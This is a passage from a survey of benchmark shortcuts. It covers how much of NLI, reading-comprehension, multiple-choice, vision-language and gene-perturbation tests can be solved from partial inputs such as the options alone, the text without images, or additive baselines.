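Replacing the crowdworkers with language models made the clues stronger. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes versions of part of SNLI in which GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers that saw only these hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) acknowledges that the comparison with SNLI is not quite even, because a large pool of people wrote the original. A single model's habits are presumably easier to learn than those of many people.

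### Reading tests without the question or the passage

A reading-comprehension item has a passage and a question about it. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) retrained existing models after removing the useful information from either the question or the passage. They paired each passage with a random question, or they replaced the passage, in some tests with gibberish that still contained the possible answers. Most scores below are accuracies, but SQuAD uses F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

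| Test | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses the word missing from the next sentence from ten candidates. The story was unnecessary for verbs and prepositions, presumably because the sentence around the gap was enough. But the scores in the verb and preposition rows come from an older model, which scored only 35.0% on names with the full input, compared with 74.9% for the newer model in the third row. A better model might have benefited from the story.

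In Who-did-What, a model must choose which person in a news article fills a gap in a sentence about the same events. A model given only the article answered 52.2% of the questions correctly, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorized facts about particular people. They attribute the lower partial-input scores on CNN to the fact that its creators replaced all names with codes. That probably contributed, but guessing is also much harder on CNN, where a passage contains 26 candidates on average, compared with 3.5 for a Who-did-What item.

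Models often didn't need to see the question to answer correctly in bAbI, a collection of 20 artificial tasks built from templates. A model given only the passage scored at least 50% on 14 of the tasks. On two of those, it matched the model given both the passage and the question, which had a perfect or nearly perfect score. On another task, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the model given both. But some of the comparisons are unreliable. On bAbI's third task, the model scored 60% without the question and 39% with it, so the version given both had evidently trained badly.

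SQuAD was the hardest to answer from part of the text. Its answers are stretches of text from the passage, and each passage comes with many questions, so a model given only the passage can't determine which answer is wanted. The question-only score is less reassuring, because the model had to pick its answer out of random words and had little general knowledge. A current language model may well be able to answer some SQuAD questions without the passage.

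Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the full-input scores are out of date, but the partial-input scores are still minimums for what a model can score from part of the text.

### Two-step questions with one-step answers

HotpotQA is supposed to test whether a model can combine facts from two paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was established to protect. The model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. The model also receives eight irrelevant paragraphs as distractors, but none of them is about an animal, so it can find the answer in the bonobo paragraph without using the one about the reserve.

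Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that can't combine paragraphs. It reads the question with one paragraph at a time, proposes an answer from each, and estimates how likely each paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. This model reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best model on the public leaderboard. It still scored 52.1 when given only five words of each question, starting with the question word.

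They also tested people on 200 "bridge" questions, in which one fact leads to the next as in the bonobo example. With all ten paragraphs, people scored 87.4. Without one of the two necessary paragraphs, another group scored 82.1. Some may have known the missing fact already, but a close reading of 100 such questions points to flaws in the dataset:

| What the question required | Share |
|---|---|
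| Both steps | 27% |
| One step, because the distractors were too weak | 35% |
| One step, because part of the question was enough | 26% |
| One step, because the question only ever had one | 8% |
| Unclear, because the answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

HotpotQA also contains comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first. The single-paragraph model was close to chance on most of these, so the claim that questions require two steps of reasoning holds better for them.

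Since weak distractors were the most common flaw, Min and colleagues replaced them with paragraphs likely to mislead their model. The model's score fell to 46.8, but retraining on similar distractors brought it back up to 60.1. Adding more distractors was only somewhat more effective, as the model still scored 53.1 with 500 distractors when both necessary paragraphs were present.

### Choosing an answer without the question

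Today, the most common test of this kind for language models is to show them the options of a multiple-choice item without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this with four open models on three popular benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text). The models were given a few examples in the prompt but no special training. In 11 of 12 cases, they scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, and Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag.

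Training a model on the options raises such scores further. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on held-out items in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
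| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right one easier to spot. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Without the question, untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better.

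Chandak and colleagues treat these scores as a minimum for the share of items that a model can solve without the question, but some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share $s$ of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy $a$ at chance level $c$ is

$$a = s + (1 - s)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

This gives 19% of items for MMLU, 34% for MMLU-Pro and 83% for HellaSwag. A model may also need training to detect the clues. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro with the question removed.

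More capable models can beat chance from the answer options alone, without being trained to do so. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Without the questions, step-by-step reasoning before the answer raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning hardly helped. With the questions, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in 25 combinations according to the paper's results, or 27 according to its introduction.

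### An exam for judges

The newest results come from Ukraine's public exam for appeal court judges. Ovcharov (2026, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for the exam's 11,990 four-option items. The model chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ovcharov showed it each item's options eight times, in random orders. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would be expected to achieve this on fewer than one.

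Some models score above chance without reading the options. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" on 92% of a subset of the items. A is correct on 29% of them, so this habit alone would give a score of 28.7%, close to the model's actual 29.2%. Ovcharov therefore multiplies how often a model picks each letter by how often that letter is correct, adds the results, and subtracts the total from the model's score.

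Ovcharov made the subset by removing every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, and nine more for which it had given too few readable answers. This left 8,128 items. Haiku scored 20.4% on them, but four stronger models still did well.

| Model | Score without the question | Expected from letter habits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
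| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |

The other 14 models that had played no part in the selection scored at most about three points above what their answering habits alone would give. Filtering with one model therefore left many clues that better models could use, which matters for attempts to repair benchmarks by filtering.

The problem depends on how the options are written. On LEXam, a set of law exams, the same test gave chance-level scores. Its options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without them.

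### How do the models do it?

Memorization is one possible explanation, since most of these tests have been public for years. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues gave models the question but left the options blank, made them all identical or omitted them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed, and almost none beat the baseline. The experiment would not detect a model that remembered the text of the answer but not its letter.

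Ovcharov instead hid one wrong option and asked models for its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word 8.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 6.4% of the time, so both had probably seen some of the exam. But without the question, they were no better at answering those items than the others. There were too few of those items to rule out a moderate effect. Ovcharov also did not run this probe on GPT-5.6, which had the highest score.

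The options may also reveal the answer, either individually or as a group. Balepur and colleagues had models judge each option in isolation. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have compared them. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with isolated options. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may be enough to identify the correct ending.

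In the judges' exam, the correct option often stands out because it sounds like real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the Civil Code, and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Ovcharov doubts that models succeed by recognizing quotations, because a search for each option in the text of Ukrainian laws scored only 12.8%. But this score counts every item without a single clear match as wrong. With random guesses on those items, the search would score about 33%, not far below Haiku's 38.3%. Recognizing quotations may therefore explain a good part of Haiku's result, though not the scores near 50%.

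Models given only the answer options may infer the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and then answer it, which requires some of the knowledge the item is meant to test.

In 2025, Balepur and colleagues examined the strategies in 180 written reasoning traces from three models on ARC. Some traces relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated options that were false in themselves, looked for patterns or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if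 it chose a wrong one. Superficial cues appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

This is good evidence that models can reconstruct questions, but it doesn't show how much of their accuracy depends on doing so. A model that had seen the item in training might produce the same trace, and a trace may not reflect what led to the answer. In one of the checks the traces passed, GPT-5 could identify the model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. But this agreement between traces and answers doesn't show that one caused the other.

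### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the options and any clues they contain. The model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. The researchers compared this with other scoring methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured each method's agreement with the program on a scale where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 with a very small model doing the checking. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

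On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when models had to answer without options, and some models changed rank. Options help even a model that reads the question, for example because it can try again if its result is not among them, so clues that work without the question don't explain the whole drop.

Answer matching also requires questions that make sense without their answer options and have only one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only such questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and report that this removed more than half. Many of the removed questions relied on the options to show what kind of answer was needed and how specific it had to be.

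## How much of an image or video benchmark can be answered without looking?

In visual question answering, a model answers written questions about a picture. A blind baseline is a partial-input baseline that is given the text but not the picture. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that VQA, an early benchmark, already came with question-only scores in 2015. Models did well on VQA by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Its 2017 successor, VQA 2.0, therefore paired each question with two images that have different answers. A blind model gives the same answer for both images, so it can be right for at most one of them.

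The problem returned with vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. In 2024, MMStar was built by excluding candidate items that language models had answered correctly without the image, then choosing the final set by hand. Work on MMMU-Pro also started by removing text-answerable items from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images. Such filters only catch items that a model can already answer without the image, so they miss items that a model could learn to answer that way.

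### What a model knows and what it can pick up

Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut. One is a knowledge shortcut, which relies on what a language model learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. For example, "How tall is the refrigerator?" hardly requires a picture, because most refrigerators are about the same height.

A statistical shortcut relies on regularities in the benchmark's questions and answers. VSI-Bench has questions about videos of rooms, and over half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that involve one. A model could not infer this from general knowledge, but after seeing enough of these questions it could learn to always choose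 the books and be right on 94% of the questions that involve them.

Enlarging the language model inside a vision-language model can raise its blind score, meaning its score without the images or video, on one benchmark but not on another. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one model, LLaVA-OneVision. On MMMU, the blind score rose with size, and enlarging the language model helped more than giving the model the images. On VSI-Bench, the blind score stayed flat, so the larger models' extra knowledge was of little use there.

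Some items allow both shortcuts. Dishwashers barely vary in size, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size from general knowledge or from the answers to other dishwasher questions. Either way, the item is a poor test of whether the model can judge size from a video.

### Training a blind model on the test set

To find statistical shortcuts, Brown and colleagues propose the Test-set Stress-Test, which applies five-fold cross-validation to a benchmark's test items without their images or videos. They assign the items to folds at random. In each round, they fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four folds, then score it on each item in the fifth.

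The score on a single item is its bias score, $s(x)$. For a multiple-choice item, it is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. For a numerical question, the model gets partial credit for a close answer. The average bias score estimates how much of the benchmark a blind model can solve. To separate what the model learned from what it already knew, one subtracts its zero-shot score, which is its score before any of this training:

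$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{zero-shot}}(x)$$

Suppose an item asks whether the books or the lamp is closer, and the correct answer is the books. Before training, the model might give the books a probability of 0.5, and after training 0.9. The bias score is 0.9, and 0.4 of it comes from the other test items. If the lamp were the correct answer, the bias score would be 0.1 and the difference −0.4. Training on a false pattern would therefore bring no gain on average. (These probabilities are invented.)

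The procedure uses the test set because most benchmarks for these models come without training data, and a separate training set might not share all the test set's peculiarities. It takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 items in VSI-Bench. The resulting score doesn't predict how an ordinary model will do, since developers are not supposed to train on test answers. However, a model can legitimately train on data made from the same templates, and such data contain many of the same regularities.

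The table shows the results, with gains calculated from unrounded scores. The last column gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, a much larger model, on the multiple-choice items without pictures and without this training. Its scores are not directly comparable with the others, most of which are averages of probabilities.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, trained | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
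| VSI-Bench, all items | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Before training, the blind model scores about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which is what guessing among four options would give. On MMStar, this is because the benchmark's makers had removed the items that language models could answer blind. On VSI-Bench, the questions are about particular rooms that the model has no information about, and before training it has not learned the patterns in the question templates either. Training on other items teaches it those patterns and raises its score by 13.6 points. On MMStar there is less to learn, and the gain is 5.4 points.

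On MMMU, training brings almost no gain, but GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the items correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from pretrained knowledge, which fits the effect of model size. That knowledge may include remembered answers, since MMMU is public and some of its items may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data. This test can't distinguish a remembered answer from one worked out from knowledge of the subject.

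The table's result of no gain on MMMU is also less certain than it appears. Counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities gives a gain of 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. There were also only 847 multiple-choice MMMU items to learn from. On CV-Bench, repeated runs gave gains of about 13 to 18 points, so its statistical shortcuts may be as strong as those in VSI-Bench.

Random folds can exaggerate the gain when several questions are about the same video, because the answer to one may help with another. Brown and colleagues repeated the test on VSI-Bench with all questions about a scene in the same fold. The gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of it comes from patterns that hold across scenes. They also use bias scores to choose which items to remove, a method they call Iterative Bias Pruning.

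### Blind scores in 2026

The broadest recent audit is by Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*. They collected 23,250 items from 18 popular benchmarks and had five models from different companies answer each item eight times from the text alone. Accuracy was highest, at 66.7%, on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and was 51.2% on MMMU.

Yuan and colleagues removed yes-or-no items that five models answered correctly more than 80% of the time on average, and used a 50% cutoff for other items. This eliminated 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the collection. The share removed depends on the choice of models and thresholds. Most of the five models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. An item that only one of the five could answer would have stayed in, since its average would be 20%.

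Models can score well without seeing the images even on a benchmark meant to exclude questions answerable from text alone. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests, selected with the aim of keeping only those that require a diagram, chart or other visual evidence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.92% when it received the text and the visual evidence separately, and 64.01% when it received only the text. Without the visual evidence, five models averaged 51.47%, compared with 25.92% for random guessing. All five answered the same 497 questions correctly, whereas five random guessers would be expected to all be correct on about three.

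Dang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary test-taking skill. They classified Gemini 3 Pro's blind responses and found that 78% relied on subject knowledge or on eliminating implausible options. Another 10% included a claim to remember the question, but only 54% of those answers were correct. Of the 253 claims, 56 matched the original exam source exactly. Excluding those items hardly changed the models' scores with the images.

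This makes wholesale memorization unlikely, though a model may remember an answer without mentioning it. But this evidence doesn't support the claim that every question requires the picture. A student who eliminates three options without looking at the chart has used a real skill, but hasn't shown that they can read charts. Dang and colleagues judged that 185 questions, about 7%, can be answered from the text, which is far too few to explain Gemini 3 Pro's score.

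### How the blind test affects the blind score

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without the images or videos. Two of the benchmarks use video and three are medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. On every benchmark, each model's blind accuracy was greater than the accuracy it gained when the images or videos were added. The six included MMMU-Pro, so its filter had left in many questions that these newer models could answer blind.

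The percentage of accuracy that a model keeps is easy to misread, because it includes lucky guesses. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro kept 73% of its accuracy on VMMU. A random guesser would have kept 29%. After subtracting chance from both of its scores, Gemini kept 61%:

$$\frac{64.01 - 25.92}{87.92 - 25.92} = 0.61$$

Correcting for guessing matters more for yes-or-no questions. If a model scores 80% with the pictures and guesses at random without them, it will still score about 50%, which is more than 60% of its original accuracy.

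Blind scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Asadi and colleagues gave their models the usual question without mentioning that the picture was missing. The models often described a picture that did not exist and answered on that basis, which the researchers call mirage reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. A blind audit that announces the missing picture may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from the text. Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong answers, so its blind scores may also be too low.

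Training can raise blind scores much further. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The comparison with radiologists is uneven because they had not studied thousands of similar questions. But a text-only model can't have learned to read X-rays, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read them.

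Blind scores are low on some benchmarks. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which open models answer 40–69% of the original questions with the image and only 5–9% without it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared ten kinds of material, from X-rays to documents, and found that the image raised accuracy by only 1 point for one kind and by 77 points for another.

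Ahmed and colleagues also report that, for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Such figures are hard to interpret because, on four-option questions, at least one of five independent random guessers would be right 76% of the time. The paper therefore treats the figure as a description of how these models behaved, not as an estimate of how much information the images add.

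Their paper also explains why training on such data may not teach a model to look. It compares the lowest average loss (the training error) that any model can reach with the lowest that a model which ignores the image can reach. The difference is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. The right side is the image's unique information plus the synergy. If it is close to zero, a model that never looks has nearly the lowest possible loss, and training gives it little reason to change.

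### When the question can be dropped

A blind baseline can't detect items that a model can answer from the picture and the options without reading the question. Madaan and colleagues tested for these items, as well as for items answerable without the image, in their survey of 23 benchmarks. They ran three open models from 2024 under four conditions and took a majority vote of the answers. The models saw each item in its original form, with the image from another item, with the question from another item, and with both replaced, which served as the random baseline.

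Only four of the benchmarks depended solely on the combination of picture and question: MME, POPE, V* Bench and a set of questions about COCO photographs. POPE asks whether a particular object is in the picture. For the same set of images, the answer is "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, so neither the picture nor the question is enough on its own, much as in the XOR dataset.

On other benchmarks, the models beat the random baseline even with the wrong image, by 35 points on AI2D, 26 on GQA and 11 on MMMU. On MMBench, they beat it by 41 points with the right image and the wrong question. In one such case, a model picked out the symbiotic relationship in a picture although the question was about something else.

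MMStar and MMMU-Pro also have image-only shortcuts. Madaan and colleagues argue that efforts to remove text-only shortcuts have introduced image-only ones. The survey doesn't establish this, because it covered only the finished benchmarks, not the versions before each repair. A simpler explanation is that the makers filtered only for text-only shortcuts. Removing questions that can be answered from the text alone would raise the share that can be answered from the image alone, even if nobody added any.

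The text-only score on the COCO questions was barely above chance overall, but it was substantial for questions about relative location. Qwen3-VL, a more capable model from late 2025, showed the same kinds of dependence when Madaan and colleagues ran it on four of the benchmarks. They did not retrain any model on partial inputs, so their scores are minimums for what a model could learn from each source.

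Image-only shortcuts can survive even when benchmark makers look for them. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, wrote 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language by hand. During development, they showed models the image and options without the question, and revised multiple-choice items that the models still answered correctly more than about 60% of the time. They also reworked or removed questions that models could answer without the image. These are the final multiple-choice scores, in percent:

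| Model | Full item | Without the question | Without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking) | 64.1 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| Random guessing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Random guessing scores so low because a model gets credit only if it chooses the correct option every time the options rotate through the possible positions. Under this scoring, including the question added only about 8 to 15 points, while including the image added 37 to 57. Models still scored well above chance without the image, so the text-only check had also missed some questions that can be answered without looking.

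As in the text-only tests, models may often infer the missing question. If an item shows a castle and lists the names of four castles, a model still has to recognize the castle, but it doesn't have to understand a question in Polish, which is part of what the benchmark is meant to test. The yes-or-no items did not have this problem, since scores without the question stayed close to 50%. On the open-ended items, scores without the question fell to zero.

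### Needing the picture but not the object

POPE passes both of the tests above, yet a model can do well on it without seeing the object it is asked about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models fall to near chance on POPE with no image. They then removed a random 75% of the image tokens, the pieces of visual information that a vision-language model passes to its language model. For two of the models, accuracy fell by only about 3%. This may be because each token already contains information from other parts of the image.

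Changing the image gives clearer evidence. Lan and colleagues took pictures that contained the object in question and blacked out its pixels. Seven models answered "yes" to 93–99% of the questions before the change and 67–94% after it. The black shape may have given away some objects, so the researchers also covered the whole rectangle around each one. The "yes" rate fell to 44–84%.

When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time, although the correct answer was now "no". The rest of the scene probably explains many of these answers, since a baseball field suggests a baseball glove. Neither a blind baseline nor a swapped question would reveal this shortcut, which relies on other parts of the picture.

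### Diagnosing single items

Averages for a whole benchmark don't show which items to keep. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to classify each item by how models answer it when given neither the image nor the text, only the image, only the text, or both. Their method, SRCoD, estimates the probability of a correct answer in each condition ($p_0$, $p_v$, $p_t$ and $p_{vt}$) and calculates four scores from these probabilities. The table gives the scores for two invented items. Both have $p_0 = 0.25$, $p_v = 0.30$ and $p_{vt} = 0.90$, but $p_t$ is 0.35 for item A and 0.90 for item B.

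| Type of item | Score | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | $\min(p_v, p_t) - p_0$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mainly the image | $p_v - \max(p_t, p_0)$ | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Mainly the text | $p_t - \max(p_v, p_0)$ | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Both together | $p_{vt} - \max(p_v, p_t)$ | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The highest score determines the type, so item A requires both sources and item B requires only the text. If a benchmark reported only the accuracy with both sources, the two items would look equally good.

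Using raw success rates for these probabilities would make the result depend heavily on which models took the test. SRCoD instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. The probability that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P = \sigma\left(m_0 + c_v m_v + c_t m_t + c_v c_t m_{vt}\right)$$

where $c_v$ is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if it doesn't, $c_t$ does the same for the text, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Each $m$ depends on the model's ability with that kind of information and on how difficult the item is in that respect. The last term counts only when the model has both sources. SRCoD also uses a separate estimate of the item's redundancy, unique information and synergy as a starting point, and gives it less weight when it is ambiguous.

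Zhang and colleagues checked the classifications against human labels for 1,000 items each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. SRCoD agreed with people on 61.3% of the items, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method, 41.5% for simple differences in accuracy and 25.0% for random choice. Because SRCoD disagreed with people on nearly four in ten items, it is more useful for selecting items to inspect than for deciding which to delete.

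Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, because a person who happens to know a fact will consider the text sufficient. The models are another source of error. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the models are bad at reading molecular diagrams, an item may appear to require both sources when it doesn't, which is another instance of the weak-probe problem.

### Shortcuts in tests of when not to answer

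Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when the picture lacks the necessary information. A shortcut on these benchmarks is any clue, in the question alone or the picture alone, that reveals whether the question is answerable. To look for such clues, He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the text or only the image of each item. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations to predict whether the item was answerable.

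The text-only classifier reached 90.2% accuracy on MM-UPD and 68.7% on TUBench. The image-only classifier scored 60.9% on TUBench overall, but 99.7% on one group of items where the benchmark's makers had created unanswerable questions by blanking out table cells. An empty cell makes a question unanswerable only if the question is about that cell, but in these items it was an almost perfect sign that the model should decline.

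He and Chen built VAD-R, a benchmark without such clues, from unedited photographs. When eight open models had to notice the missing evidence themselves, they declined to answer only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions. They identified 78.0% of these questions when the prompt asked whether each question was answerable. Existing benchmarks often offer "unanswerable" as an option, so their scores may be closer to the second figure than to the first.

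On VAD-R, both classifiers scored about 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The text-only score is partly a result of how He and Chen selected the questions. They had removed questions when a similar classifier, using the same model's representations, could predict from the text whether they were answerable. A stronger model might still find clues, as happened with the Ukrainian judges' exam. The image-only result is better evidence because He and Chen did not use an image-only classifier to choose the items.

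## Does the same problem affect benchmarks in biology, privacy and AI safety?

Outside language and vision, the information withheld from a baseline may be the name of the gene that an experiment changed, the protein that a drug should bind to, or the AI model that a privacy attack is supposed to examine, rather than a passage or a picture. The evidence is most detailed for gene experiments, where researchers have compared the same few baselines with many models and argued about how to score them.

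### Changing two genes at once

In a gene perturbation experiment, biologists raise or lower the activity of one or two genes in many cells and measure the activity, or expression, of thousands of other genes. There are too many pairs to test them all, so researchers train models to predict the results. A model that has learned how genes act in pairs should predict interactions, where changing two genes together has a different effect than expected from changing each one alone.

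Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models on data from a line of leukemia cells. Five were foundation models, which learn from data on many cells before researchers adapt them to a task. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

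They used two baselines. The no-change baseline predicts the expression of untreated cells, whichever genes the experiment changed. The additive baseline adds up the measured effects of the two genes:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the average expression after changing gene A or gene B alone, and $y_0$ is the expression in untreated cells. This is an additive model, so it can't represent an interaction between the genes. Neither baseline uses any data on pairs.

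Suppose a third gene has a log expression of 5 in untreated cells, 6 after a change to gene A and 7 after a change to gene B. The additive baseline predicts 8 when both are changed. A measured value of 7 would indicate a "buffering" interaction, where the combined effect is weaker than the sum, and 9 would indicate a "synergistic" one, where it is stronger. (Synergy has a narrower meaning here than in information theory.) Because the scale is logarithmic, the effects multiply when there is no interaction. With base 2 logarithms, the change to gene A doubles expression, the change to gene B quadruples it, and the two together should raise it eightfold.

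All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. They could still have learned something about interactions, because a model that predicts some interactions correctly can have a larger overall error if it gets the single effects wrong. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They counted a predicted interaction whenever a model's prediction differed from the additive baseline by more than some threshold, and compared these with the real interactions. Of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, 5,035 (about 4%) showed a clear interaction.

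None of the models found interactions better than the no-change baseline did. The baseline can find some because its prediction differs from the sum by exactly the two single effects, so it flags the genes that respond strongly to A and B separately. When the true response to the pair falls well short of the sum, the flag counts as a correctly predicted buffering interaction. The baseline can never find a synergistic interaction. The deep learning models rarely predicted synergistic interactions either, and were seldom right when they did.

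For genes missing from the training data, the simplest baseline predicts the average result of all the training perturbations. This is a partial-input baseline because it ignores which gene the experiment changed. No deep learning model consistently beat either this baseline or a simple linear model. The best method was a linear model pretrained on perturbation data from a different cell line, so relevant experimental data helped more than a complicated architecture.

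Earlier papers had reported better results for some of these models, partly because they compared them with weak baselines. The linear model in the paper that introduced scGPT, for example, appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. To avoid understating the models' performance, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. One group sent a correction, but it made their model's results worse.

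### Is the model or the metric at fault?

Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so a model that predicts an average gets nearly all of them about right. *Needles in the Haystack* argues that common metrics hide good predictions because noise in thousands of unaffected genes can outweigh changes in the few that respond.

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues tested whether 13 metrics could separate a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative, using 14 datasets. Many common metrics could not do so reliably. On metrics that could, such as errors weighted towards the genes that respond, deep learning models beat the no-change, average and linear baselines. The models beat the additive baseline only in some cases, so the reply is weakest on interactions.

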